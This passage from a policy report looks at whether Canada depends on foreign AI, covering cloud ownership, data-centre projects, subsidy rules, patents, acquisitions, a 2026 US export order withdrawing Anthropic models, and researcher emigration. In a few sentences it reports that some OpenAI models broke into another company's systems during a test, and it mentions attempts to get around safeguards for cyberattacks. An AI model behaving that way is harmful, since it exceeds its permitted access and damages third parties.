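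Other sources give lower numbers. IRPP, a Montréal think tank, attributed 60 percent of the Canadian cloud market to five American companies in an earlier estimate, and the NATO Association of Canada gives roughly 60 percent of cloud capacity for the big three alone. Five companies cannot hold a smaller share of a market than the three largest of them, so these estimates must cover different markets or different years. A definition that includes privately hosted systems, for example, would give Canadian telephone companies and IBM a larger share. All the estimates give American firms most of the market, but the share they leave for Canadian alternatives ranges from 15 to 40 percent.

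### Bell, Telus and Microsoft

*Bell's Saskatchewan AI Data Centre Takes Shape Ahead of 2027 Opening* (Quintet, 2026) reports that more than 500 people were working on the Sherwood site in October 2026. All four first-phase buildings were going up, and the first data hall was due in the first half of 2027. When complete, the 300 MW site will match all the AI capacity that BCG found in Canada in 2025.

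The 1.2 GW version is much less certain. Bell announced it at the Canada Investment Summit on 14 September, with more than C$50 billion of capital investment. Saskatchewan called this the largest private investment in Canadian history, according to paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026). The additional 900 MW rests on a non-binding memorandum with the province (Telecompaper, *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*) and still needs customers, power and approvals (Friesen, 2026, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*).

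Bell has not said who would own the chips, but its first phase gives a clue. That phase includes C$1.7 billion for the buildings and C$10 billion from the tenants. Four times those amounts is about C$7 billion and C$40 billion, and their sum of C$47 billion is close to the announced total. If Bell keeps to its policy of not buying chips, perhaps four-fifths of Canada's largest private investment would be equipment owned by the tenants, and their nationality would matter more than Bell's.

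Telus, Bell's main rival in the west, has gone further than Bell on ownership, but at a smaller scale. In September 2025 it opened what it calls a sovereign AI factory in Rimouski, Québec, where it rents out Nvidia chips that it owns. Canadians own as much of the operation as they can reasonably expect to. But Telus does a lot of business in the United States, so American courts probably have jurisdiction over it.

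Microsoft is spending more than either. In December 2025 it said it would invest C$19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027, including more than C$7.5 billion in the following two years. It owns and runs the machines in its Canadian cloud. It promised to process Canadian users' Copilot requests inside the country and to defend their data against foreign demands. These promises offer more protection than just keeping the data in Canada, but Microsoft is an American company and must obey a final order from an American court.

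| Site | Stands in | Who owns and runs it | Whose chips | Can US courts reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Cambridge | Ontario | CoreWeave (US) runs it | CoreWeave's, from Nvidia | Yes |
| Bell, Sherwood, first phase | Saskatchewan | Bell (Canada) owns the buildings; Cerebras and CoreWeave (US) run the machines | The tenants', from Cerebras and Nvidia | Yes |
| Telus, Rimouski | Québec | Telus (Canada) | Telus's, from Nvidia | Probably |
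| Microsoft's Canadian cloud | Ontario and Québec | Microsoft (US) | Microsoft's, mostly from Nvidia | Yes |

### Does the owner's nationality matter?

In late November 2026 Ottawa tied its computing subsidies for Canadian companies to who owns the provider. Its C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund now covers up to 80 percent of a bill from a "sovereign" provider, but only up to 50 percent of one from the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. In the fund's first phase the rate was 67 percent for both, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026). *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) reports that a sovereign provider must now be incorporated in Canada, have ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority, and keep its machines and its customers' data in the country.

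The preference is strong. On a bill of C$1 million, a start-up would pay C$200,000 if its provider was Canadian-owned and C$500,000 if it was not. A Canadian-owned provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign one before it became the more expensive choice for the start-up.

Many lawyers and consultants think this rewards the wrong thing. In *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, written for the law firm Osler, Fekete and Salloum (2025) argue that the risk of foreign access to Canadian data is small and that customers can control it by technical means, such as holding their own encryption keys. They cite British Columbia as a warning. The province strictly limited where public bodies could keep personal information after the September 2001 attacks, when Canadians worried about new American surveillance powers, but dropped the strictest rules in 2021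 so that public bodies could use modern tools. Europe's Gaia-X project, which began in 2019 to reduce reliance on foreign clouds, has not been widely adopted despite billions of euros of investment. Deloitte also argues that a system can meet sovereign requirements without getting every component from Canadian-owned firms.

One sceptic, speaking at the August webinar on sovereign AI that Lowey covered, said that companies seeking government contracts or subsidies had stirred up the debate, and that banks were being lobbied to use Canadian-owned AI services. Ottawa's new rates will give such companies more reason to lobby.

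The objection has some force on foreign access to data. In *Digital Sovereignty*, a framework paper from November 2025, the Government of Canada found no documented case of a foreign government seeking a Canadian enterprise's data from its supplier. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Fekete and Salloum acknowledge, the cloud companies' transparency reports do not usually give separate figures for data stored in Canada. But even if such orders were common, a supplier's nationality would be a poor safeguard. American courts can order a company of any nationality to hand over records if it controls them and has enough links to the United States. A Canadian-owned provider with a large office in Chicago can qualify for the 80 percent rate although American courts can reach it, while the Canadian subsidiary of a Norwegian company with no American business would get 50 percent although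 they probably could not.

Geist (2025) calls the result a catch-22, because small Canadian providers may be beyond the reach of American courts but lack the money to build a strong alternative to the hyperscalers, while larger ones tend to do business in the United States. A better rule would test legal exposure directly. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* proposes that a cloud should count as sovereign only if no foreign law can compel its operator to disclose Canadian data, people accountable under Canadian law run it day to day, and Canada keeps control of the encryption keys for sensitive data. Canadian ownership would not guarantee a pass, and a European-owned firm might meet some of the conditions.

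The objection is less convincing when applied to the owner's other powers. An owner keeps the profits, can sell the company and decides whose orders to fill first when computing is scarce. Computing is already scarce. Ali Asaria of the software company Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". Scott explains that data-centre developers need large purchase commitments before they can borrow, so they prefer an established foreign customer with good credit to a young Canadian company.

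Canadian ownership does not solve that problem by itself, since Bell also rented Sherwood to large American firms. Location and contract terms can matter more than the owner's nationality, but only if a government negotiates the terms while the company still needs something from it. Policy Options argues that Saskatchewan should have used its control of electricity to require a minimum share of capacity for Canadian users, an auditable record of where data goes, and a part of the site run by an operator outside American jurisdiction. The federal plan would similarly secure 500 MW for Canadian AI companies through guarantees and advance purchases.

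### Fifty frontier models, or none

Counts of AI models by country depend on which models are included and which country gets the credit. The best-known count, in Stanford University's annual AI Index, uses a list of "notable" models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. A model can qualify by improving on the previous best results, being cited by many researchers or being used by many people. In the index, Canada had four notable models in 2023, against 61 for the United States, and one in 2024, against 40. With numbers this small, one laboratory's publishing schedule can produce a fall from four to one.

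Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) ranks models by performance instead. Only seven countries had a model in the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Microsoft also estimates how many months each country's best model trails the American frontier. Israel was furthest behind, at 11 months, so Canada's gap was smaller than that in late 2025. Canada's result is respectable, but a place in the top 200 is not very demanding, since a single American company may have a dozen models on the list. A gap of several months also matters more in 2026 than it did two years earlier, because models now improve faster.

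Using a looser definition, Shandal and colleagues credit Canada with "50+ frontier models" in their BCG count. ISED, which also wants to present the country well, claims only one frontier company, Cohere, and by California's stricter test Canada had none in July 2026. The BCG count must include many models that are far from the leading edge, so it doesn't show that Canada could replace Claude or ChatGPT.

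Canada's share of AI work also depends on how that work is credited to countries. Google DeepMind has researchers in Montréal, and a count by researcher location could assign their work to Canada, while a count by head office would assign it to the United States. The question of which country to credit also arises for Cohere, a Toronto company whose investors include Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce. The C$1.6 billion that Ottawa may invest in Cohere would buy less than 5 percent of it at the reported valuation of C$35.7 billion.

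These counts do not weight models by how much Canadians use them. A country with a dozen good models of its own would still not be independent if 95 percent of its AI use went to foreign ones. Canada is not unusual in relying on foreign AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, leaving all others, including rich ones such as Britain and Japan, to share the rest.

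### Who owns Canadian inventions

A patent names both the inventors and the owner, usually their employer, and they can be in different countries. Aidan Gomez, who now runs Cohere, was a University of Toronto student interning at Google when he helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The American patent lists him among the inventors and Google as the owner. Canada can therefore claim a share of this patent only when patents are counted by inventor.

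Jim Hinton, an intellectual-property lawyer in Ontario, counted the patents of researchers whom the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy supports. By his figures, which were in circulation by 2024, foreign companies owned about three-quarters of the patents, Canadian companies about 7 percent, and Canadian universities most of the rest. Many leading researchers at the three national institutes also hold posts at companies such as Google and Nvidia, and what they invent there belongs to that employer whether or not federal money helped. The count shows that Canadian talent produces patents for foreign firms, but not how many of those patents taxpayers funded.

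Patents also matter less in AI than in drugs. Companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the parameters secret, and there is no well-known case of Google suing a rival over the transformer, which Cohere's models depend on. A large patent collection still helps a growing company, because it can threaten to sue back if a competitor sues it. Canadian firms have so few patents that they have less to bargain with.

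### Selling the company

The quickest way for a Canadian invention to change hands is for someone to buy the company that owns it. Geoffrey Hinton formed DNNresearch in 2012 with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, after their neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The company had no product. That December, Hinton auctioned it by email from a conference at Lake Tahoe, and the bidders included Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu. He stopped the bidding at US$44 million and sold to Google because he preferred to work there.

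Google gained three employees and also owns the American patent on dropout, a method that Hinton's group developed in Toronto. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training to stop the network from simply memorising its examples. Hinton kept working partly from Toronto and helped found the Vector Institute, so Canada kept much of his expertise and influence. Canada lost the chance of a company growing from his work, though three researchers without a product probably would not have built one.

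Element AI had far more support. Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné and others founded it in Montréal in 2016 to bring AI research to businesses. It raised about US$257 million, including money from Québec's public pension fund manager, but struggled to turn its research into products that customers would buy repeatedly. In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it for a reported US$230 million, less than investors had put in. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers and a laboratory in Montréal but wound down most of the work for existing customers.

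Counting patents by the registered owner's address can overstate Canadian control. Many of the Element AI patents now belong to ServiceNow Canada, so they would still count as Canadian even though its California parent company controls them.

Canadian chip expertise has also gone to foreign companies. AMD became a major maker of graphics chips in 2006 by buying ATI, of Markham, Ontario. More recently, according to Signal49, AMD hired the engineering team of Untether AI, a Toronto chip company, and Nvidia bought CentML, whose software makes AI models run more efficiently. Some buyers are Canadian, such as Toronto-Dominion Bank, which bought the Toronto start-up Layer 6 in 2018 and kept its work in the country. But banks and telephone companies seldom need a chip designer, so a Canadian chip company looking for a buyer has few options at home.

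Ownership can move abroad without a sale when a company incorporates in another country. Alhamad's *Bridging the AI Policy Gap* reports that many Canadian AI founders register their companies in Delaware because American investors prefer it. In January 2026 the Californian start-up programme Y Combinator said it would stop investing in companies incorporated in Canada. It soon reversed the decision, but nearly all the Canadian companies from the programme that had reached a value of US$1 billion had already become Delaware corporations. Surveys may still list these companies as Canadian, and their founders and engineers may still work in Toronto.

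Tenstorrent, an AI chip company that began in Toronto, has moved most of its operations to the United States and kept a smaller presence in Canada. In November 2026 it was lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts, according to McIntyre.

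## Can Canada be cut off? The June 2026 US order and the law behind it

In June 2026 Washington cut off Canadians' access to Anthropic's two newest models, then restored it less than three weeks later. Americans lost the models too, and older versions of Claude kept working throughout. A cut-off can therefore happen, but it is harder to say what the next one would look like, because that depends on why this one was so broad and so short.

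### From early access to shutdown

Canada had only just obtained access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company let about 50 organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Evan Solomon confirmed the same day that Ottawa had joined through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

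A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two new models that share one underlying system. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, while Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went on sale to everyone. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

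Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, but it obeyed the order. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Most Canadians lost a product that had been on sale for three days. The cyber centre may have lost nothing. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that it had access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter covers Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models", which could include the preview. Britain was no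 better off, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again to allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The same day, OpenAI agreed, at the administration's request, to release its new GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, all in the United States, according to *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026).

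The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had added a stricter filter and promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Anthropic was still discussing when Glasswing's international partners could have Mythos 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

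### A private letter to one company

US export law relies mostly on published lists of goods and countries. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government does not publish it. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never before used one to control access to an AI model, or applied one to every foreigner in the world.

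Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously applies to ordinary Canadian users. Mayer Brown says it is unprecedented to base such a broad licence requirement on these grounds.

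Lawyers also dispute whether the department can control a model at all. The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. Copying a model's parameters to a computer abroad would be a fairly clear case of export, but Anthropic's customers never receive the parameters. They only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely in this way is not an export.

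In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote use. Its passage suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but unclear. He thinks the government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

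Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 statute and said Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The model had been available for only three days, so either firms now rebuild their products around a new model within days or Legion's lawyers overstated the harm. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that no longer exist, so the court may not decide whether this one went beyond the statute.

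In November, a new American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took a different approach to remote use. It restricts shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It leaves the status of models unsettled. Canada is not among the five countries that newly need licences for the chips, but Canadian data centres that want them must check who owns and controls their customers. The rule therefore limits whom a Canadian-owned data centre can serve, even if no American company helps run it.

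### How Canadians reacted

Carney was in Ireland, on his way to a G7 summit, when reporters asked him about the order. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to build and diversify (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He compared the situation to Canada's dependence on the United States for more than 70 percent of its exports.

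Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call", according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, though he has a commercial interest in that view because Cohere sells an alternative. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, saw an investment risk for provinces that are counting on data centres. Bell's site in Saskatchewan faces this risk because its tenants are American companies, which Washington could also order to stop serving foreign customers. The tenants could still use the site to serve Americans, but Canadians would then be supplying land and electricity for a service they could not use.

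The order did not change the policy that Carney had launched eight days earlier, but it gave ministers a better argument for it. In September, Solomon told a Montréal conference that without building at home Canada would have to "rent" AI from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*). Washington has not objected in principle. At a July briefing, the US embassy in Ottawa supported Canada's sovereign AI goals and asked for more partnership, according to Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership*. The embassy did not announce any guarantee of access.

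### Data demands

The CLOUD Act, which Canadians often discuss together with the June order, creates a different risk. It lets American courts order US companies to hand over data they store in Canada, while the service keeps running. Congress passed the Act in 2018, after Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. Investigators need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer.

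A provider can hand over only the data it has kept. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. If a Canadian hospital used the model, an American warrant could therefore reach about a month of its conversations at any time. A supplier that deleted each conversation immediately would have almost nothing to hand over.

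The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object if disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Canada and the United States began negotiating such an agreement in 2022. Until one is in force, a provider that wants to protect a Canadian customer has to rely on more general legal arguments.

The two risks call for different protection. Encryption keys held by the customer can keep stored files from an American court, but they don't help a customer whose model has been switched off. An agreement on access to models would not protect medical records. Running a model on Canadian-controlled machines helps with both risks.

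### Limits that developers set

Anthropic kept Canada waiting for Mythos longer than Washington did. Ottawa joined Glasswing eight weeks after the model was announced in April, while the June shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic chose which organisations could have the model first, and most of the well-known ones were American, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. At the time, Solomon called the restriction "the responsible path".

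Developers have since become more cautious. In July OpenAI paused training its models after some of them broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

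A pause of this kind applies to Americans as well as Canadians, and there may be good safety reasons for it. But if Anthropic gives new models to chosen partners in the meantime, as it did with Mythos, a Canadian bank or power company's access will depend on Anthropic's private list. Those left off the list cannot appeal, and no trade agreement covers the decision. The best protection is to be a partner Anthropic wants to include early, which is how the cyber centre got access.

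### What Canadians could switch to

Older American models worked as a fallback in June. Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's tests suggested that the newest model had no advantage on the disputed task, since several weaker models produced the same results. A firm that had kept its old settings could have returned to Opus 4.8 in minutes, and one with a rehearsed exit plan could have moved to another supplier.

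Whether this fallback works depends on Washington's aim. In June officials were worried about what the newest models could do, so their order did not cover older ones. An order meant to pressure Canada could cover every model from every American company.

Open-weight models are safer from that kind of order, because neither a government nor the developer can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the test. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *What comes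 next with open models*, by an analyst at Interconnects, gives a range of six to 18 months.

The lag also varies by task, and in cyber defence it has shrunk quickly. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network. It completed the whole exercise once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 81 percent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the new model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). In early December,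 K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on one widely used index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

Someone in Canada has to run these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just loading it takes 2,800 gigabytes of chip memory, or about 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. A province could afford that, but serving every hospital and tax office at once would take many more chips, and the province could not buy them in the week of a cut-off.

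Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing may limit their export too. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). The draft has not stopped releases, as Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

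The danger for Canada is that Beijing could later refuse a licence for a new model. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Canada would keep every model it had already downloaded, but if closed models kept improving, a fallback six months behind would be 18 months behind a year later. Open-weight models are therefore good protection against a sudden cut-off but much weaker against a long one.

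Canadian suppliers are a third option. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own machines, though they are less capable than the leading American models. Cohere's Canadian ownership protects customers only in part, because the company relies on CoreWeave's data centre in Cambridge and on Nvidia's chips. The US also has a much firmer legal basis for controlling chips than for controlling remote use, since shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. Canadian-owned machines would still give customers more time, because chips already installed would keep working for years, whereas Fable 5 disappeared within hours.

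### Proof of vulnerability, or of restraint

Woodward and Rogoyski think the order established that a government can withdraw a frontier model by administrative order, without notice, and that customers usually have no claim under their contracts because the supplier has done nothing wrong. Earlier debate had only supposed this. Officials published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The two computer scientists compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

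The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with Europeans who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. According to press accounts, the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, Americans included. When that failed, officials turned to export law, the strongest law available, which lets the government stop foreigners from receiving technology. No American law gives it a clear power to recall an AI model from the domestic market. On this account, the order excluded Canadians because officials had to use export law. Christakis still thinks dependence on the United States is real, because one government's decision was enough to take the models from everyone at short notice, and he wants much better procedures next time.

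He is probably right about the motive. There is no public evidence that anyone in Washington wanted to harm Canada, and the order was a strange way to do it because it also hurt the United States. Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the administration that it had taken the best tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind", according to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought that Chinese competitors had gained from the confusion. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thought the government worried that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

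But much of that pressure existed because Americans had lost the models too, and they may keep them next time. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can tell Canadians from Americans, it can obey the next order without cutting off its American customers. Something like this already happened in the last days of June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back first and OpenAI kept its preview inside the United States.

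Christakis mentions an earlier example from the 1990s, when Washington restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans used it freely. The rules lasted for most of the decade, then collapsed because people could copy the software and publish the methods. Open-weight models could undermine new controls in a similar way, but only while they stay close to the frontier.

Canada would also have less influence alone than it had in June as one of many countries. It accounted for 2.1 percent of Claude use in August 2025, so a ban on Canadians alone would cost Anthropic about a fiftieth of its business, while a ban on all foreigners would cost it much of its business. However, Canadian and American banks, power grids and armed forces are so closely connected that weakening Canada's cyber defences would also expose American systems.

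Delayed access to the newest models is therefore a more realistic danger than losing all American AI. Khan described this danger to the August webinar, and it has already happened twice, once because of Anthropic and once because of Washington. How much a delay matters depends on whether a slightly older model is good enough, which is the subject of the earlier disagreement. A three-week delay hardly matters to a clinic that uses AI to draft letters, but it could matter a great deal to the cyber centre, which has to fix weaknesses before attackers with newer tools find them.

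### What would settle it

Washington's response to a second security scare would be the best evidence. If it exempted Canadian hospitals, banks and government agencies from the start, the June order would look like a mistake that officials had learned from. If Americans kept access to a model for months while Canadians had none, the argument that cut-offs end quickly would no longer hold. An order that covered older models, or that came during a trade dispute and without a security reason, would be worse, because it would show Washington was willing to use access as a bargaining tool.

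Congress could also help settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bureau would then have clear authority for orders like the June one, and Canada could no longer hope that a court would stop them. A published rule might still be better for Canada than the present uncertainty, because American export rules let most controlled goods go to Canada without a licence, and a rule for AI models could include the same exception. Private letters are less predictable because an official can leave the exception out, as Lutnick did.

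Ottawa could ask for that exception directly. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access. A useful guarantee for Canada would name the institutions it protects, require notice before a withdrawal, and cover models already in use as well as new ones. It would also treat Canadians who work for American AI companies as Americans. Galileo suggests that even close allies do not fully trust such promises, since a president who can sign one can usually withdraw from it. A guarantee would be more convincing after Washington had kept it through a dispute that gave it a reason to break it.

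## Who gains when Canada supplies talent, data and electricity

Canada grew rich partly by selling raw materials to bigger economies, so a country can do well by supplying other countries' industries. Industries grew up around some of those exports, while others left little behind when prices fell. Canadian economists have argued about why since the 1920s. Their answer is one way to test Cohen's warning that Canada could become a "research supplier" to the AI industry.

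### Fur, wheat and linkages

The economic historians Harold Innis and W. A. Mackintosh explained Canada's development through its staples, the raw materials that dominated its exports at different times, such as fur, cod, timber and wheat. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Staple Thesis*, Mackintosh saw Canada growing into a mature industrial economy, while Innis saw a tendency for it to get stuck as a resource hinterland.

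Mel Watkins, a former student of Innis, turned their histories into a theory of growth. His paper *A Staple Theory of Economic Growth* (Watkins, 1963) called the staple approach "Canada's most distinctive contribution to political economy". In the theory, an export enriches a country through linkages, the other industries that grow up around it. Wheat had three kinds of linkage. Farmers needed harvesters and railways, which created work for the industries that supplied them (backward linkages). Millers could grind the wheat into flour before it left the country (forward linkages). Farmers and railway workers spent their earnings on boots and stoves that Canadian factories could make (final demand linkages). According to the encyclopedia entry *Staples and Staple Theory*, the economist Albert Hirschman added a fiscal linkage, the income that governments get from the staple and how they spend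 it.

Canadians do not automatically get the business that linkages create. In Stanford's (2020) collection *The Staple Theory @ 50*, Abraham Rotstein writes that little of Canada's early industry would have appeared without a tariff to keep out American goods. After the Second World War, Canadian firms were often slow to pursue new opportunities, and foreign owners took many of them.

Alberta's oil sands are a more recent case. Stanford's *Why Linkages Matter*, written in 2013 when he was a union economist, cites an estimate that bitumen's spin-off benefits were five times larger in the United States than in the other Canadian provinces. American manufacturers supplied most of the equipment. Canada's trade deficit in mining equipment had reached almost C$8 billion a year, and ten Canadian refineries had closed since 1990. The comparison leaves out Alberta, which gained a great deal in wages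 and royalties, so it is better evidence of weak economic links to the rest of Canada than of a bad deal for the country overall.

Watkins's theory works better for comparing two versions of the same export than for deciding whether an export is worth having, because it doesn't specify how strong the linkages must be. Helleiner (2013), in *Staples Theory on the International Stage*, lists what economists ask about foreign-owned mines and oil fields in poor countries: what infrastructure the export needs and whether that infrastructure helps anything else, whether there are significant domestic linkages, and where the income goes. These are good questions to ask about a data centre too.

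### Where Canadian-trained researchers go

Most people who study science in Canada stay. Statistics Canada's *Retention of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and computer science graduates in Canada* (2025) matched university records with tax files and found that 89 percent of Canadian students who finished a degree in those fields between 2015 and 2018 still filed a Canadian tax return three years later. The rate was lower for the people AI companies most want to hire, at 83 percent for those with doctorates and 77 percent for computer science graduates of high-ranking universities, compared with 90 percent for computer science graduates of other institutions.

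A missing tax return does not prove that someone left, because some people stay and don't file. But graduates of the best universities are unlikely to do this much more often than others, so emigration probably explains most of that 13-point gap.

Canada keeps more foreign science and technology graduates than it loses Canadian ones. In 2021 Canadian institutions gave science and technology degrees to about 63,000 Canadians and 25,000 international students. About 64 percent of international graduates were still filing Canadian tax returns after three years. If the 2021 class behaved like earlier ones, about 16,000 foreign graduates stayed and about 7,000 Canadians left or stopped filing. The balance is probably less favourable now because Ottawa has restricted study permits since 2024. In June 2026 BCG reported that Canada had fallen from among the top three destinations for highly skilled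 people to seventh, with the largest one-year loss of share among major destinations. Osman (2025) reports in *Highly educated and skilled immigrants are twice as likely to leave Canada* that immigrants in AI, software and cybersecurity leave at above-average rates.

The evidence on whether Canada keeps its best AI researchers is limited. *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports figures from the American think tank MacroPolo on researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation at the AI conference NeurIPS, roughly the top 2 percent of the field. Of those who had done their graduate studies in Canada, 37.5 percent still worked there in 2022 and 43.8 percent worked in the United States, compared with 50 and 25 percent in 2019. The 2022 percentages match six and seven people out of 16. If the group was that small, one researcher moving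 to the United States would change the result by about six points. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to guide policy.

MacroPolo also put Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers at 10 percent in 2019 and 3 percent in 2022. The share fell partly because the conference included many more Chinese researchers. Marceau, Létourneau and colleagues still use the 10 percent figure, taken from a federal consultation document, in *The Rise of the Canadian Venture Scientist*, a January 2026 paper by Mila and the consulting firm Bain. They argue that Canada should have a matching share of venture capital for AI, which would mean increasing that funding fivefold, from about C$2 billion to C$10 billion a year. By the same reasoning, a 3 percent share of researchers would call for an increase of only about half.

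### Who employs the ones who stay

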